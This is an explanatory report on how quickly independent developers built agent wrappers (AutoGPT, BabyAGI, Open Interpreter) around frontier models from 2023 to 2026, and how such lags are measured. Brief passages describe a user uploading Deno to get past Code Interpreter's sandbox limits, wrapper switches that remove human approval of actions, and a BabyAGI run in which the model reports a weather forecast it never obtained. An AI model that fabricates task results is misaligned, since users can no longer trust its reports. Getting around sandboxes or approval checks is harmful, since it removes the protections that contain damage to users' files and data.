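# How quickly outsiders turn new AI models into agents, 2023 to 2026

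## What a wrapper adds to a model, and how the lag is measured

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act, such as by running commands on a computer, clicking through websites, sending messages or working on a task for days. Sometimes the company that developed the model builds this software, but very often someone else does. Since early 2023, independent programmers, start-ups and academics have built agents on successive frontier models (the most capable general models available at a given time), in some cases before the model's developer offered its own agent.

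The time outsiders take to turn a model into an agent matters because developers test the model before they release it, and what it can do afterwards depends partly on what people attach to it. For example, a model cannot move money without access to a bank account, but an agent built by an outsider might give it that access.

Engineers call the software around a model a "scaffold" or "harness", and "wrapper" covers both. A first-party wrapper comes from the model's developer, and a third-party wrapper comes from anyone else. An affordance is anything the model can do only because it is connected to a tool, a data store or an account.

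### Text in, text out

Outside software reaches a model through an API (application programming interface), which accepts a request over the internet and returns the model's reply. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who use the company's Claude models, begins with a nearly minimal request: the name of a model, a limit on the length of the reply, and the message "Hello, Claude". The API returns "Hello!" and some data about the exchange, including how many tokens, or word fragments, the model read (12) and wrote (6).

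After that the model keeps nothing. To continue the conversation, a program has to send all of it again, including the model's replies, with the new message at the end. The programmer can even make up those earlier replies, and the model will continue from them.

OpenAI's guide for programmers likewise describes each request as "independent and stateless". Anthropic and OpenAI both now offer to store a conversation on their own servers. Anthropic's trial feature keeps it until five minutes after the last request, and OpenAI keeps it for 30 days by default. This saves the programmer some resending, but the model still has no memory of the conversation. OpenAI charges for every earlier token with each new request because the model has to read them all again.

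A model on its own can explain how to delete a file but cannot delete one. Grootendorst (2026), in *A Visual Guide to Agent Harnesses*, distinguishes the model's weights from everything that writes prompts, executes tools, stores sessions and enforces limits. The wrapper can be small. TinyAgent, a teaching example that Grootendorst wrote with a co-author, turns a model on the user's own machine into an agent in about 600 lines of Python. Wrappers can also be very large. Grootendorst considers four popular open-source wrappers to be completely different agents, even with the same model inside. They range from the minimal Pi to OpenClaw, which can talk to its user through more than 30 chat channels.

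### One turn of the loop

In a guide to testing tools, Anthropic describes simple agentic loops as "while-loops wrapping alternating LLM API and tool calls". Such a loop does little more than call the model, run whatever tool the reply requests, and repeat until a reply requests none. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a single turn through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Most other agents follow the same steps. In Bolin's example, a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file.

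1. The wrapper assembles a prompt. It contains general instructions, a list of the tools on offer, the rules on which folders the agent may write to, the folder it is working in and, last, the user's request.
2. The wrapper sends the prompt to the model. The reply contains no diagram. It contains a structured request to run a command that prints the README file.
3. The wrapper runs that command on the user's computer and appends both the request and the output to the prompt.
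4. The wrapper sends the longer prompt. The file's contents are now part of what the model reads, and its next reply can request another command, for instance one that writes a diagram into the file.
5. This goes on until a reply holds a message for the user and no tool request. The turn is over, and control returns to the user.

A tool consists of a short description that the model reads and some code that the wrapper runs. Codex gets its tools from its own code, OpenAI's servers (web search, for example) and the user, who usually attaches them through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models. Adding a tool doesn't require retraining the model, so people without access to its weights can do it by writing a description and a function.

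Each call in the loop resends the history, so the total number of tokens sent grows with the square of the number of calls. If each round adds 1,000 tokens, a fifty-round conversation is 50,000 tokens long, but the wrapper has sent 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 50,000 = 1,275,000 tokens. OpenAI's servers can reuse earlier computation only for the opening part of a prompt that exactly matches the start of a previous one. A change near the beginning prevents reuse of everything after it, so Codex adds new material at the end where it can. The context window also limits how many tokens a model can handle in one call, so once a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, a step Bolin calls compaction.

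A wrapper gives a model memory across days in the same way, by saving text and putting it back into later prompts. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as a hierarchy of files in Markdown, a plain-text format.

### Four intervals, one invented project

Suppose a developer releases a new model to the public on 1 March. On 15 March, outsiders publish Heron, an agent that uses the model to operate a web browser. The developer releases its own browser agent on 1 June, which can also run tasks on a schedule. Heron gains this ability by 4 June. On 27 November, a tester shows that Heron, still using the March model, completes 80% of a fixed set of booking tasks, a score no wrapper had reached with that model before.

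| Interval | From | To | For Heron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-to-wrapper lag | A model's release | The first public third-party wrapper that runs on it | 14 days |
| Copying lag | A first-party (or commercial) agent feature | The first public outside version of it | 3 days |
| Outsiders' lead | The first third-party version of an affordance | The developer's own version | 78 days |
| Time to useful performance | A model's release | Some wrapper makes it do a stated task at a stated success rate | 271 days |

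Depending on how the lag is measured, outsiders took three days, two weeks or nine months, or were eleven weeks early. All four figures are correct, so a writer could choose one to alarm or reassure readers.

The intervals can also change independently. The outsiders' lead shrinks if developers release their own agents sooner, even if outsiders carry on as before. Time to useful performance depends on the success rate the tester requires, and at 50% Heron might have passed in May. The model-to-wrapper lag doesn't measure quality, so a wrapper that appeared after two weeks could be good or bad.

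### Which day to count from

Measuring even a single interval requires choosing one of three dates for the model and one of four for the software project, which gives twelve possible pairs. A model has an announcement, often a period of limited access for selected users (staged access), and a day when the API opens to everyone. A software project has a first commit (the first saved change in its version history), then a public announcement, a first version that a stranger could use, and at some point wide adoption.

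Claude Code shows how much the choice of start date can change the measured lag. *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026* (Zaninotto, 2026) dates the first commit in Claude Code's public repository (the online folder that holds a project's files and history) to 22 February 2025. Staufer and colleagues give an initial release on 24 February and a general release on 22 May. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent from outside Anthropic, has a first commit of 21 March. That is 25 days after Claude Code's initial release, which looks like a copying lag, but 62 days before its general release, which looks like an outsiders' lead.

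A first commit has a precise date, but it may contain almost nothing and may stay private for months. A company can also work on a product for a year and then publish a repository with a fresh history. Claude Code is closed source, so the history of its public repository cannot show when Anthropic started work.

The date of wide adoption is the least precise of these dates. The usual measure is stars, the bookmarks that users give to projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Star History's *Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT* lists 187,900 stars on 1 November 2026 for AutoGPT, one of the first agents of 2023. This total does not show when people adopted the project, and the same page's log of AutoGPT's daily popularity rankings starts on 24 September 2023, six months after the first commit.

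Different questions call for different pairs, and these are the defaults:

| Subject | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|
| Self-directed loops and memory after GPT-4 | Announcement of the model | Project's first commit |
| Running code on the user's own computer | Public release of the first-party feature | First public outside version |
| Controlling browsers and desktops | First usable outside version | Public release of the developer's own |
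| Agents that keep running and answer in messaging apps | First public outside version | Public release of the developer's own |
| New models in existing agents | Opening of the API | First wrapper release that supports the model |
| Wrappers that work well | Opening of the API | First published result at the stated success rate |
| Safety testing and gradual deployment | Start of limited access | First public outside wrapper |

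Comparisons of who came first use public dates for both sides, so that neither gets credit for private work. For the loops that followed GPT-4, the lag is measured to the first commit rather than the launch, because the first commit better shows how soon anyone began. For safety testing, the lag starts at limited access, the earliest date, because that is when people outside the company can first use the model.

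### How a lag can shrink while nobody speeds up

Suppose releases come every T days and a programmer starts an agent on a date unrelated to the release dates. The programmer is as likely to start early in an interval as late in it, so the latest model will be T/2 days old on average. If the time between releases shrinks from 120 days to 30, the average measured lag falls from 60 days to 15, even if programmers do nothing differently.

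Real releases are less regular than that. If they arrive at random, as in a Poisson process, a release is equally likely at every moment whatever happened before, and the average age of the latest release is T instead of T/2. The average is higher because long gaps take up more of the calendar, so a random date is more likely to fall in one. In general, the average age is E[X²]/(2E[X]), where X is the length of a gap and E stands for the average. This gives T/2 for equal gaps, where E[X²] = T², and T for Poisson gaps, where E[X²] = 2T².

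The measured lag also depends on whose releases count. If three developers each release a model at random times, every 120 days on average, together they release one every 40 days on average. The same projects then look three times as quick when the lag is measured from the latest frontier model by any of the three as when it is measured from one company's latest.

If developers are responding to a release, more projects should start in the days just after it than chance would produce. If projects start at random, 1 in 60 will start within two days of the latest release when releases come every 120 days, and 1 in 15 when they come every 30 days. A single fast project is therefore weak evidence of a response if many people were building. Among 100 unrelated projects that start at random between two releases 120 days apart, there is an 81% chance that at least one starts in the first two days.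 This problem doesn't apply to a project that needs something only the new model can do, because it could not have worked earlier.

With more builders, the first one tends to finish sooner, even if nobody works faster. If N builders all start on release day, and each independently takes a time that follows an exponential distribution with mean m, the chance that any one builder is still working after t days is e^(−t/m). The chance that all N are still working is (e^(−t/m))^N = e^(−Nt/m), so the time until the first one finishes is also exponential, with mean m/N. If m is 100 days, the first of 10 builders finishes after 10 days on average and the first of 1,000 after 2.4 hours, while the average builder takes 100 days in both cases.

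That last figure is so small because the exponential curve sets no lower limit on how quickly a builder can finish. If every builder needs at least c days, the average for the first becomes c + m/N, where m is now the average time beyond the minimum. A larger crowd can push the lag down towards c but not below it, and c itself falls only if the work gets easier. A better test of whether people have become faster is the time it takes a tenth of them to finish, which in the example without a minimum is 10 or 11 days whether there are 10 builders or 1,000. That test requires knowing N, and hardly anyone does, because builders who give up leave few traces. A lag that shortens because more people are building isn't evidence of quicker work, but it still matters to a developer worried about misuse, since one working agent is enough to do harm.

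Leaving out abandoned or slow attempts also makes the average lag look too short. Suppose ten teams try to build an agent on a new model. Two succeed after 5 days and three after 30. The other five need 200 days, by which time there is a newer model and nobody pays attention. The average is 110 days for all ten teams, but only 20 for the five that people remember.

Slow projects are also missing from a recent model's record simply because they have not finished yet. If build times again follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 100 days, about 26% of builders have finished 30 days after a release, in an average of 14 days. Comparing that with the 100-day average from a full record for a 2023 model makes builders appear to have become seven times as fast. To avoid this error, the comparison should cover only what appeared within the same window after each model's release, such as the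 first 30 days.

### Where the dates come from

The most useful source of first-commit dates is Zaninotto's audit, which the software company Marmelab published in September 2026. It covers 246 open-source repositories that either describe themselves as harnesses or are large, popular and contain one. Zaninotto's team downloaded each repository with its full history and recorded the date of the earliest commit. That date is 16 March 2023 for AutoGPT, 13 March 2024 for the coding agent OpenHands and 16 April 2025 for OpenAI's Codex. The Codex date fits Bolin's remark that OpenAI launched the tool that April.

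The audit covers only harnesses for software development, so it is of little help with browser agents or personal assistants unless they also write code. A first commit shows when the repository began, but the agent inside it may be newer, as in big projects that added a harness later. The table also includes some entries that are not agents, such as collections of add-ons and Microsoft's teaching material for beginners.

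Name changes also make projects harder to trace. The table lists projects under their present names. One agent went from Clawdbot to Moltbot to OpenClaw within weeks, according to a CNBC headline that Staufer and colleagues cite. Cloning a repository solves part of this problem because the clone includes the project's history. It does not help when a team starts a new repository under the new name, or when the launch announcement uses a name that nobody searches for any more.

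Of the 28 repositories with the most stars, three have first commits in 2023, two in 2024, eleven in 2025 and twelve in the first nine months of 2026. All 28 had been active within the previous two months or so, and projects that people started in 2023 and dropped in 2024 have had little chance of ranking near the top. The rise in first commits is therefore weak evidence of a surge in agent-building, though there may well have been one.

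*The AI Agent Index*, a documentation project by academics at MIT, Cambridge and other universities, has a similar problem. Its first edition (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) recorded deployment dates for 67 systems as of 31 December 2024, about half of them from the second half of that year. It excluded AutoGPT, which it classed as a development framework, and open-source systems that were no longer competitive, "often due to age". Excluding older systems in this way inflates the share of recent ones.

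The 2025 edition covers fewer products in more depth, with 30 chosen from 95 candidates. A product qualified if it had enough public interest (20,000 GitHub stars, for example), if its developer was worth at least $1 billion, or if its developer appeared on certain industry lists. *Further Details*, on the AI Agent Index website, states that agent releases are accelerating and reports that 24 of the 30 products were released or received major agentic updates in 2024 and 2025. That count is weak evidence of a trend because it combines new products with new features in old ones and includes only products that were prominent at the end of 2025.

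A more basic drawback of the 2025 edition for measuring lags is that its rules call for release dates only to the nearest month, although the entry for Claude Code gives exact days. If a model comes out in May and an agent in June, the gap could be anywhere from one day to sixty. The Index is more useful for first-party products, many of which are closed source (23 of the 30 are fully closed) and have no public repository history to clone.

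Larger datasets exist, but they track the use of agents. alteredcraft's *AI Agent Adoption in Public GitHub Repositories* draws on an October 2025 scan of more than 217,000 repositories for the configuration files that coding agents leave behind. The scan stops at projects with 200 stars. Those files can show roughly when a project adopted an agent, which may be long after the agent first appeared.

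## Self-directed loops and memory after GPT-4

In the spring of 2023, two small open-source projects, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, let a person set a goal once and then used the model's own output to supply each next step. The loop inside Codex, by contrast, stops once the model has answered the user. AutoGPT and BabyAGI also tried to give the model notes that it could use later in the run.

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its strongest model, on 14 March 2023 (Guzman, 2023, *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*). Toran Bruce Richards, who runs a software company in Edinburgh, started AutoGPT that week. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, wrote BabyAGI. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, traced BabyAGI to a fad for using ChatGPT as a start-up "co-founder", which Nakajima wanted to automate completely. Richards also began with business,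 and AutoGPT was originally called Entrepreneur-GPT.

### AutoGPT, one turn at a time

A copy of AutoGPT's early history on the code-hosting site GitLink includes the log of a run, GitLink's *Adds the 3rd message log file to the repository*. It begins like this:

1. **Goals.** The prompt gives the model a role and two goals, to increase its net worth and to develop and manage businesses. It lists twelve commands, such as searching Google or registering an account, and a format for replies.
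2. **Plan and self-criticism.** The model's reply contains a thought, some reasoning, a four-item plan and a criticism. The first criticism is a reminder to pick an idea that is simple and legal.
3. **Command.** The same reply requests a Google search for simple and profitable online business ideas.
4. **Result.** The search results come back as the next message. The model reads them and asks for a summary of the first article.
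5. **Memory.** The model asks to save one line listing the article's main ideas. The next prompt repeats all the original instructions and adds that line at the end.

The model soon requested a command that wasn't on the list, "Evaluate and select ideas", which came from its own plan, and got back an error message. It then started a second copy of GPT-4 and asked it to choose, and that copy chose blogging with affiliate marketing. The first copy saved the choice to memory and promptly repeated the mistake, requesting a command to "develop and implement" the blogging strategy.

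In this design, the plan and the self-criticism could affect the run only as text that the model read on later turns. The format also put the command before the reasoning. Since a language model writes from left to right, the reasoning came too late to improve the command in the same response.

Richards added this log to the project just before adding the code for a loop. The error messages also vary in wording and capitalization from one turn to the next. Both details suggest that a person was running the commands and typing in the results.

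The first version of the code, GitLink's *Adds beginings of autonomous loop using gtp-4 api*, sent a prompt to GPT-4, printed the reply and waited for a person to type something. It carried out no commands. A bug also kept earlier messages from reaching the model. The program calculated how many to include by subtracting the prompt's length in characters from a limit of 2,000 tokens. Because the prompt was longer than 2,000 characters, the result was negative, and the program skipped the first few hundred messages, which in practice meant all of them.

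A later version in GitLink's copy raised the limit, which fixed the bug, and fed the result of each command back to the model. However, the commands were placeholders. When the model issued a web search command, the program printed a sentence announcing the search and returned that sentence as the result. Memory didn't work either, because the prompt listed "memory_add" as the command for saving notes while the code recognised only "commit_memory".

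Richards's early README for *Auto-GPT*, the public project on GitHub, lists internet searches, access to popular websites, file storage, and both long-term and short-term memory. This list repeats, almost word for word, the resources listed for the model in the first prompt, so it is poor evidence of what worked. The README is more informative about control. By default, the user had to type "NEXT COMMAND" to approve each action. A continuous mode, which Richards described as potentially dangerous, removed that check. Later versions also let users set their own goals by entering a name, a role and up to five sub-goals.

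### BabyAGI's to-do list

BabyAGI had no menu of commands. It kept a list of tasks and used the model in three roles, each with its own prompt. Nakajima's first README on GitHub sets out an endless loop:

1. **Execute a task.** The program takes the first task off the list and sends it to the model along with the overall objective.
2. **Store the result.** The program saves the reply in Pinecone, a commercial vector database.
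3. **Create new tasks.** The model receives the objective, the latest result and the unfinished tasks, and writes further tasks.
4. **Reorder the list.** The model receives the whole list and returns it in a new order.

The script was 140 lines long, and only 105 of those were code.

LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* rebuilds the loop with LangChain, an open-source library for linking calls to models. In its sample run, the objective is to write a weather report for San Francisco, and the first task is to make a to-do list. The list had five tasks after the agent completed one, and nine after it completed two. Nakajima had already warned of this in *Task-driven Autonomous Agent Utilizing GPT-4, Pinecone, and LangChain for Diverse Applications*, which GPT-4 wrote from his code. It describes the system and lists among the risks that the agent might create tasks faster than it completes them.

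The second task in the sample run was to gather data on the day's expected temperatures. The model reported a forecast of 55 to 68 degrees Fahrenheit, although it had no access to one. On the next task it gave a range of 60 to 70. LangChain's guide describes BabyAGI as an agent that can "generate and pretend to execute tasks".

Nakajima's original version did not act on its responses, according to Kahn. The prototype behind the description written by GPT-4 may have done more, since according to that description, LangChain let the agent interact with its environment. The README for the shorter public script mentions only OpenAI's and Pinecone's services. By 15 April, less than two weeks after Nakajima published the script, several developers, including a team from LangChain, had built versions that could act on the internet.

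### How a vector database serves as memory

A vector database finds stored text by its meaning. An embedding model, separate from the one that writes the replies, turns each piece of text into a list of numbers called a vector. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. LangChain's version of BabyAGI uses 1,536 numbers for each text, but two are enough to show the method.

Suppose an agent is organising a trip and has stored two results. A few days later it starts a new task, "Arrange travel to Yorkshire", which the embedding model turns into the vector (0.8, 0.3).

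| Stored result | Vector | Squared distance from the new task |
|---|---|---|
| The cheapest train to Leeds leaves at 7:10 | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.02 |
| The hotel serves a vegetarian dinner | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.61 |

To get each distance, the database subtracts the vectors number by number, squares the differences and adds them up. For the train sentence, this gives (0.8 − 0.9)² + (0.3 − 0.2)² = 0.02. That sentence, which a keyword search for "Yorkshire" would have missed, is closer, so the database returns it and the wrapper pastes it into the prompt.

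This method lets the store grow far beyond the context window, because only the few closest entries go into each prompt. But the agent cannot use an entry unless the search ranks it near the top.

An agent can also store a result and fail to use it. LangChain's version of BabyAGI saves the full text of every result, but it always searches the store using the overall objective, not the current task, and gives the model only the names of past tasks. This explains the contradictory temperatures in the San Francisco run. When the model gave a range of 60 to 70 degrees, its prompt included the name of the earlier temperature task but not the answer of 55 to 68.

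AutoGPT first kept its memory in a plain list that disappeared when the program stopped. In later instructions on GitHub, the default is a local file, with the databases Pinecone and Redis as alternatives. Kahn described the AutoGPT family of agents as connecting GPT-4 to LangChain and Pinecone, but the early AutoGPT code used neither.

### Two dates for AutoGPT

Kahn reported that Richards created AutoGPT and uploaded it to GitHub on 30 March 2023. The first commit Zaninotto found is from 16 March, two weeks earlier. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, also dates the repository's creation to 16 March, at 9:21 UTC, and lists Entrepreneur-GPT as one of AutoGPT's former names.

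The two dates mark different events. Know Your Meme's *Auto-GPT* dates the first version to 16 March and reports that the project went mostly unnoticed until the end of the month. On 30 March, Richards tweeted what he called the "latest demo", told readers that they could now give the AI any task, and pointed them to the free code. Kahn's date is therefore correct only for the public launch, not for the project's creation.

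The date the code became public is less certain. GitHub also records creation dates for private repositories, so Richards may have kept this one private until the launch. The first commit came two days after GPT-4's release, and the first public version came two to 16 days after the release.

Richards may also have taken longer than two days to build an agent. GitLink's copy shows the order of the early changes but not their dates, so the repository may have held only a prompt and some logs on 16 March.

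Nakajima shared the idea for BabyAGI on Twitter on 28 March. Ecosyste.ms' *yoheinakajima/babyagi* dates the repository to 00:40 UTC on 3 April, which was the afternoon of 2 April in Seattle.

| Date in 2023 | Event | Days after GPT-4's release |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | 0 |
| 16 March | First commit of AutoGPT | 2 |
| 23 March | OpenAI announces ChatGPT plugins | 9 |
| 28 March | Nakajima describes the agent that became BabyAGI | 14 |
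| 30 March | Richards publicises AutoGPT with a demo | 16 |
| 3 April | Nakajima creates the BabyAGI repository | 20 |
| 12 April | AutoGPT has more than 33,000 stars | 29 |
| 21 April | AutoGPT passes 100,000 stars | 38 |

Much of the attention followed a tweet on 2 April by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher then at OpenAI, who called "AutoGPTs" the next frontier of prompt engineering. AutoGPT topped GitHub's list of trending projects the next day. In another post, quoted in The Decoder's *GPT-4 goes a little AGI with Auto-GPT*, Karpathy likened one model call to one thought and argued that stringing calls together in loops produces agents that can perceive, think and act.

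Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain*, an investor's essay from spring 2023, reports that AutoGPT had passed 100,000 stars by 21 April and that BabyAGI had 12,000. AutoGPT had gained about 67,000 stars in nine days. Its total was already more than half of the roughly 187,000 that Zaninotto listed in September 2026. The stars reflect curiosity, but the same essay describes agents that often got stuck repeating one task.

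### How much of the wave GPT-4 explains

AutoGPT was a response to GPT-4. Its first loop called GPT-4 by name, and Richards presented the project as a showcase for what the model could do. But neither this nor the timing shows that GPT-4 made all of this work possible, because a programmer can respond to a new model without needing it.

The main parts of these agents predated GPT-4. *List of Autonomous LLM Agent Projects* (Konwinski, 2023), compiled at the height of the excitement, lists the forerunners. One was ReAct, a method published by Shunyu Yao and colleagues in October 2022, in which a model alternates between written reasoning and actions, such as a Wikipedia search, and reads the result of each action before going on. LangChain, also from 2022, offered programmers ready-made agents that worked in much the same way. Its creator, Harrison Chase, wrote that these agents were "NOT a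 new idea, just a reframing", and pointed to ReAct and other earlier work.

The cycle of command and result in AutoGPT was therefore at least five months old. Richards and Nakajima's main addition was the open-ended goal. A ReAct agent typically stopped when it had an answer to its question, while AutoGPT and BabyAGI kept generating new tasks.

Both could also run on a weaker model. Richards included a GPT-3.5-only mode for people without API access to GPT-4. E2B's *A simple framework for managing tasks using AI*, an entry in a directory of agents, lists GPT-3.5 Turbo as BabyAGI's default. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI releases GPT-4 and Bing Chat upgraded* noted that GPT-4 accepted requests in the same format as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which made switching easy.

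GPT-3.5 Turbo, rather than GPT-4, could explain the timing. OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to programmers on 1 March 2023, two weeks before GPT-4, at a tenth of the price of its earlier GPT-3.5 models. An agent that calls a model repeatedly is far more attractive when each call is cheap. GPT-4 itself was expensive to run in a loop. Richards put the API bill for a full day of development at up to $20.

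Many of the people who starred AutoGPT could not have run it on GPT-4. OpenAI announced on its forum that programmers would have to join a waitlist for the API, with priority for those who contributed tests of its models. According to Neowin's *OpenAI makes GPT-4 generally available to all paid API customers*, it did not open the API to every developer with a record of payment until July. But ChatGPT Plus subscribers could chat with GPT-4 from the first day, which was enough for a run with a person passing messages back and forth, like the one in AutoGPT's early log.

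The argument that GPT-4 led to self-directed agents is weakest for BabyAGI. Its public script wrote tasks, answered them in text and put them in order, none of which required a new model. The argument is better for AutoGPT, because a stronger model is more likely to stick to a required format and recover from an error message. If GPT-3.5 had failed at both, few people would have watched the demos, but launch dates and GitHub stars can't show whether GPT-4 made that difference.

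On this evidence, the projects appeared in those weeks because of GPT-4, which also helps explain why so many people looked at them. But programmers could have built similar loops without it in late 2022, so some of the ability already existed unused, a situation known as agent overhang. The two-day lag measures how soon one person applied a known method to a new model. Anyone who ran an existing LangChain agent on GPT-4 on release day would have had a lag of zero.

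### OpenAI's plugins, memory and agents

OpenAI was also connecting its models to tools, and announced plugins for ChatGPT on 23 March 2023, a week after AutoGPT's first commit and a week before AutoGPT launched. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* lists twelve companies that built the first ones, including Expedia, Slack and Wolfram. OpenAI ran two more itself, a code interpreter and a web browser. The browser found pages through Microsoft's Bing, according to *New ChatGPT Plugins Link Present-Day Internet and Third-Party Apps to Generative AI* (2023).

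A company made a plugin by publishing a machine-readable description of its service. ChatGPT's software put that description into the prompt, and the model could then call the service using the same request-and-result cycle as AutoGPT.

Going by public dates, OpenAI gave its models tools a week before AutoGPT did. Fewer people could use OpenAI's plugins because they had a waitlist, while anyone with an API key could download AutoGPT and run it on GPT-3.5.

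OpenAI was also early with vector search. When it released the plugins, five days before Nakajima described BabyAGI, it also released the code for a retrieval plugin that let ChatGPT search a person's or company's documents. BestHub lists Pinecone among the databases the plugin could use.

Plugins did not let ChatGPT set its own next task, and ChatGPT still had no built-in memory of past conversations. Both features came much later. On 13 February 2024, OpenAI began testing a memory feature that saved facts from one conversation for use in others. Most ChatGPT Plus subscribers got it on 29 April. BabyAGI's script, which kept its results in an outside database, had been public since 3 April 2023, giving outsiders a lead in memory of 316 days over OpenAI's test and 392 days over the wider release.

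The two best candidates for OpenAI's first self-directed agent are Operator, which carried out tasks in a web browser, and deep research, which planned its own searches and wrote a report. OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 and deep research on 2 February, so the definition used changes the result by only ten days. At first, both were available only to subscribers on OpenAI's most expensive individual plan.

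| Affordance | First outside version considered | OpenAI's own version | Outsiders' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | AutoGPT, 30 March 2023 | Plugins, 23 March 2023 | −7 days |
| Memory beyond one session | BabyAGI, 3 April 2023 | ChatGPT memory, 13 February 2024 | 316 days |
| Self-directed work | AutoGPT, 30 March 2023 | Operator, 23 January 2025 | 665 days |

The figure for memory is a loose comparison, because BabyAGI stored the results of tasks toward one objective, while ChatGPT's feature stored facts about its user. Both positive leads could also be too short, since someone less famous may have published a similar agent before Richards or Nakajima.

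Outsiders led OpenAI by nearly two years in self-directed work, but that is poor evidence that OpenAI could not have built such a loop sooner. The outsiders said openly that their projects were experiments. Richards asked anyone who got AutoGPT to perform well in a real business to share the results. Nakajima, who had never worked as a developer, later marked BabyAGI "Not meant for production use". OpenAI could hardly have released an agent to paying customers on those terms, and AutoGPT seldom finished anything complicated in 2023.

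## Running code on the user's own computer

In AutoGPT's early log, the run went wrong when the model requested commands that were not on its list. A wrapper can avoid that problem by offering one general tool that runs whatever code the model writes. The model can then convert a video or rename a thousand files without anyone having programmed a command for the task, but it can also delete the files.

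OpenAI offered code execution on its own servers in 2023. Outsiders soon built tools that ran code on the user's computer instead, where it could access the user's files and the internet. OpenAI and Anthropic did not release comparable tools until 2025.

### From text to a running program

Open Interpreter, an open-source program by Killian Lucas, runs in a terminal, the window in which a user types commands. One example in its README is a request to plot the share prices of Apple and Meta. The program uses the same kind of loop as Codex and offers the model a function called exec(), which runs code. The model replies with a call to exec() that contains, say, twenty lines of Python. The program prints the code and asks the user whether to run it. If the user agrees, the program runs the code on the same machine and returns the output to the model. The code can open any file that the user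 can.

Because the output includes any error messages, the model can correct its own mistakes. In Latent Space's *Code Interpreter == GPT 4.5*, an essay and podcast from July 2023, Simon Willison, a programmer who had tested OpenAI's version for months, described seeing the model write code, get an error and try again four or five times before it succeeded. Ordinary ChatGPT often left made-up functions in its answers. With code execution, it made the same mistakes but usually fixed them before the user saw the result.

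Only the wrapper handles the approval step, and a user who starts Open Interpreter with the "-y" switch is never asked to approve the code. The check also does little for users who can't understand the code they are approving. Answering questions at the launch, Lucas said the project had "a strong focus on non-programmers", who are the least likely to spot a dangerous line.

### A sandbox on OpenAI's servers

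OpenAI's tool, Code Interpreter, was one of the two plugins that the company ran itself. It used the same loop but ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment. Datanami's *OpenAI Releases ChatGPT Code Interpreter, ‘Your Personal Data Analyst’* (2023) quotes OpenAI's description of a "sandboxed, firewalled execution environment" with some temporary disk space. Latent Space lists the limits users ran into, and daily.dev, a news site for programmers, summarises how Open Interpreter's README compared the two tools.

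| | Code Interpreter, July 2023 | Open Interpreter, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the code runs | OpenAI's servers | The user's computer |
| Files | Copies that the user uploads, up to 100 MB | Anything the user can open, of any size |
| Internet | No access | Full access |
| Software | More than 330 preinstalled Python libraries | Any package or library |
| Running time | Limited | Unlimited |
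| After a timeout | The sandbox loses its files | The files stay on the computer |

Some of these limits were easy to get around. Willison compressed a 150 MB spreadsheet to get it under the upload limit, and the model unzipped it. Timeouts were more of a nuisance because they erased the files but not the conversation. The model sometimes kept writing code for the missing files and got stuck in a loop. The time limit did help at least once, when the model stopped a slow analysis of a large table and wrote a shorter program that used a sample of the data.

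The sandbox also limited the damage from bad code. Suppose a user asks for help removing duplicate photos, and the model's code treats all photos from the same day as duplicates. Code Interpreter would delete only the uploaded copies, while Open Interpreter would delete the originals. Latent Space made the same point about AutoGPT and other agents that acted on a user's live browser or desktop, where a mistake could be "catastrophic".

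With internet access, code that can read private files can also send them to a stranger. A malicious package installed by the model could do this even if the model itself isn't malicious. When a user on Product Hunt, a site where developers present new products, asked about security, Lucas pointed to the approval step. The next version would also scan packages before installing them and check code for vulnerabilities.

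OpenAI tightened its sandbox while people were using it. During the trial, Willison got Code Interpreter to run JavaScript as well as Python by uploading Deno, a program that runs JavaScript. OpenAI later blocked this and also stopped users from uploading extra Python packages.

OpenAI had no such control over what Open Interpreter did on someone's own machine. OpenAI could cut off a user's access to GPT-4, but the user could switch to another model. The release notes for Open Interpreter 0.1.0 list support for Code Llama, a model from Meta that people could download and run themselves. With that model, no outside company was involved in writing or running the code.

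### Open Interpreter came second

Code Interpreter reached the public before Open Interpreter did. OpenAI announced on 6 July 2023 that all ChatGPT Plus subscribers would get it over the next week, according to Search Engine Journal. Latent Space reports that the rollout was complete by 8 July.

*Open Interpreter*, an entry in a directory of AI software, dates the project's open-source release to 14 July. Product Hunt's *Open Interpreter* (2023) dates the public launch to 3 September. Code Interpreter was already in service by 14 July. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter is currently under maintenance* (2023) records that the company took it offline for about nine hours that day and told Plus subscribers it would be back shortly.

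Programmers had tried to clone Code Interpreter before Open Interpreter appeared. They began after OpenAI demonstrated the tool in March, months before most subscribers could use it, so the copying lag was negative when counted from the public release. Latent Space judged that these clones had "mostly flopped", and argued that this was because OpenAI's tool ran on a version of GPT-4 that was better at writing code and working through several steps alone. OpenAI had not confirmed this, and the evidence was users' impressions.

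More capable versions followed the public release:

- On 1 August, 26 days after the rollout began, the start-up E2B announced a plugin that gave ChatGPT a complete Linux computer in the cloud. According to Tizkova (2023), in *ChatGPT Plugin by E2B*, it had internet access and could run any terminal command.
- On 5 August, a programmer published the first release of codeinterpreter-api, which Ecosyste.ms describes as an open-source implementation of Code Interpreter.
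- On 3 September, 59 days after the rollout began, Lucas launched Open Interpreter.

E2B had already removed some of OpenAI's limits, but its plugin still ran code in a sandbox on a company's servers. Open Interpreter's main change was to run the code on the user's own machine without a sandbox.

### Eighteen months before the developers followed

Anthropic announced Claude Code as a limited research preview on 24 February 2025. It ran in the terminal and could read a codebase, edit files and push changes to GitHub, according to Maginative's *Anthropic Unveils Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*. The general release came three months later.

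OpenAI released Codex CLI (command-line interface), the first version of the Codex agent whose loop Bolin described, on 16 April. Willison (2025), in *openai/codex*, wrote that it "Looks like their version of Claude Code", except that it was open source.

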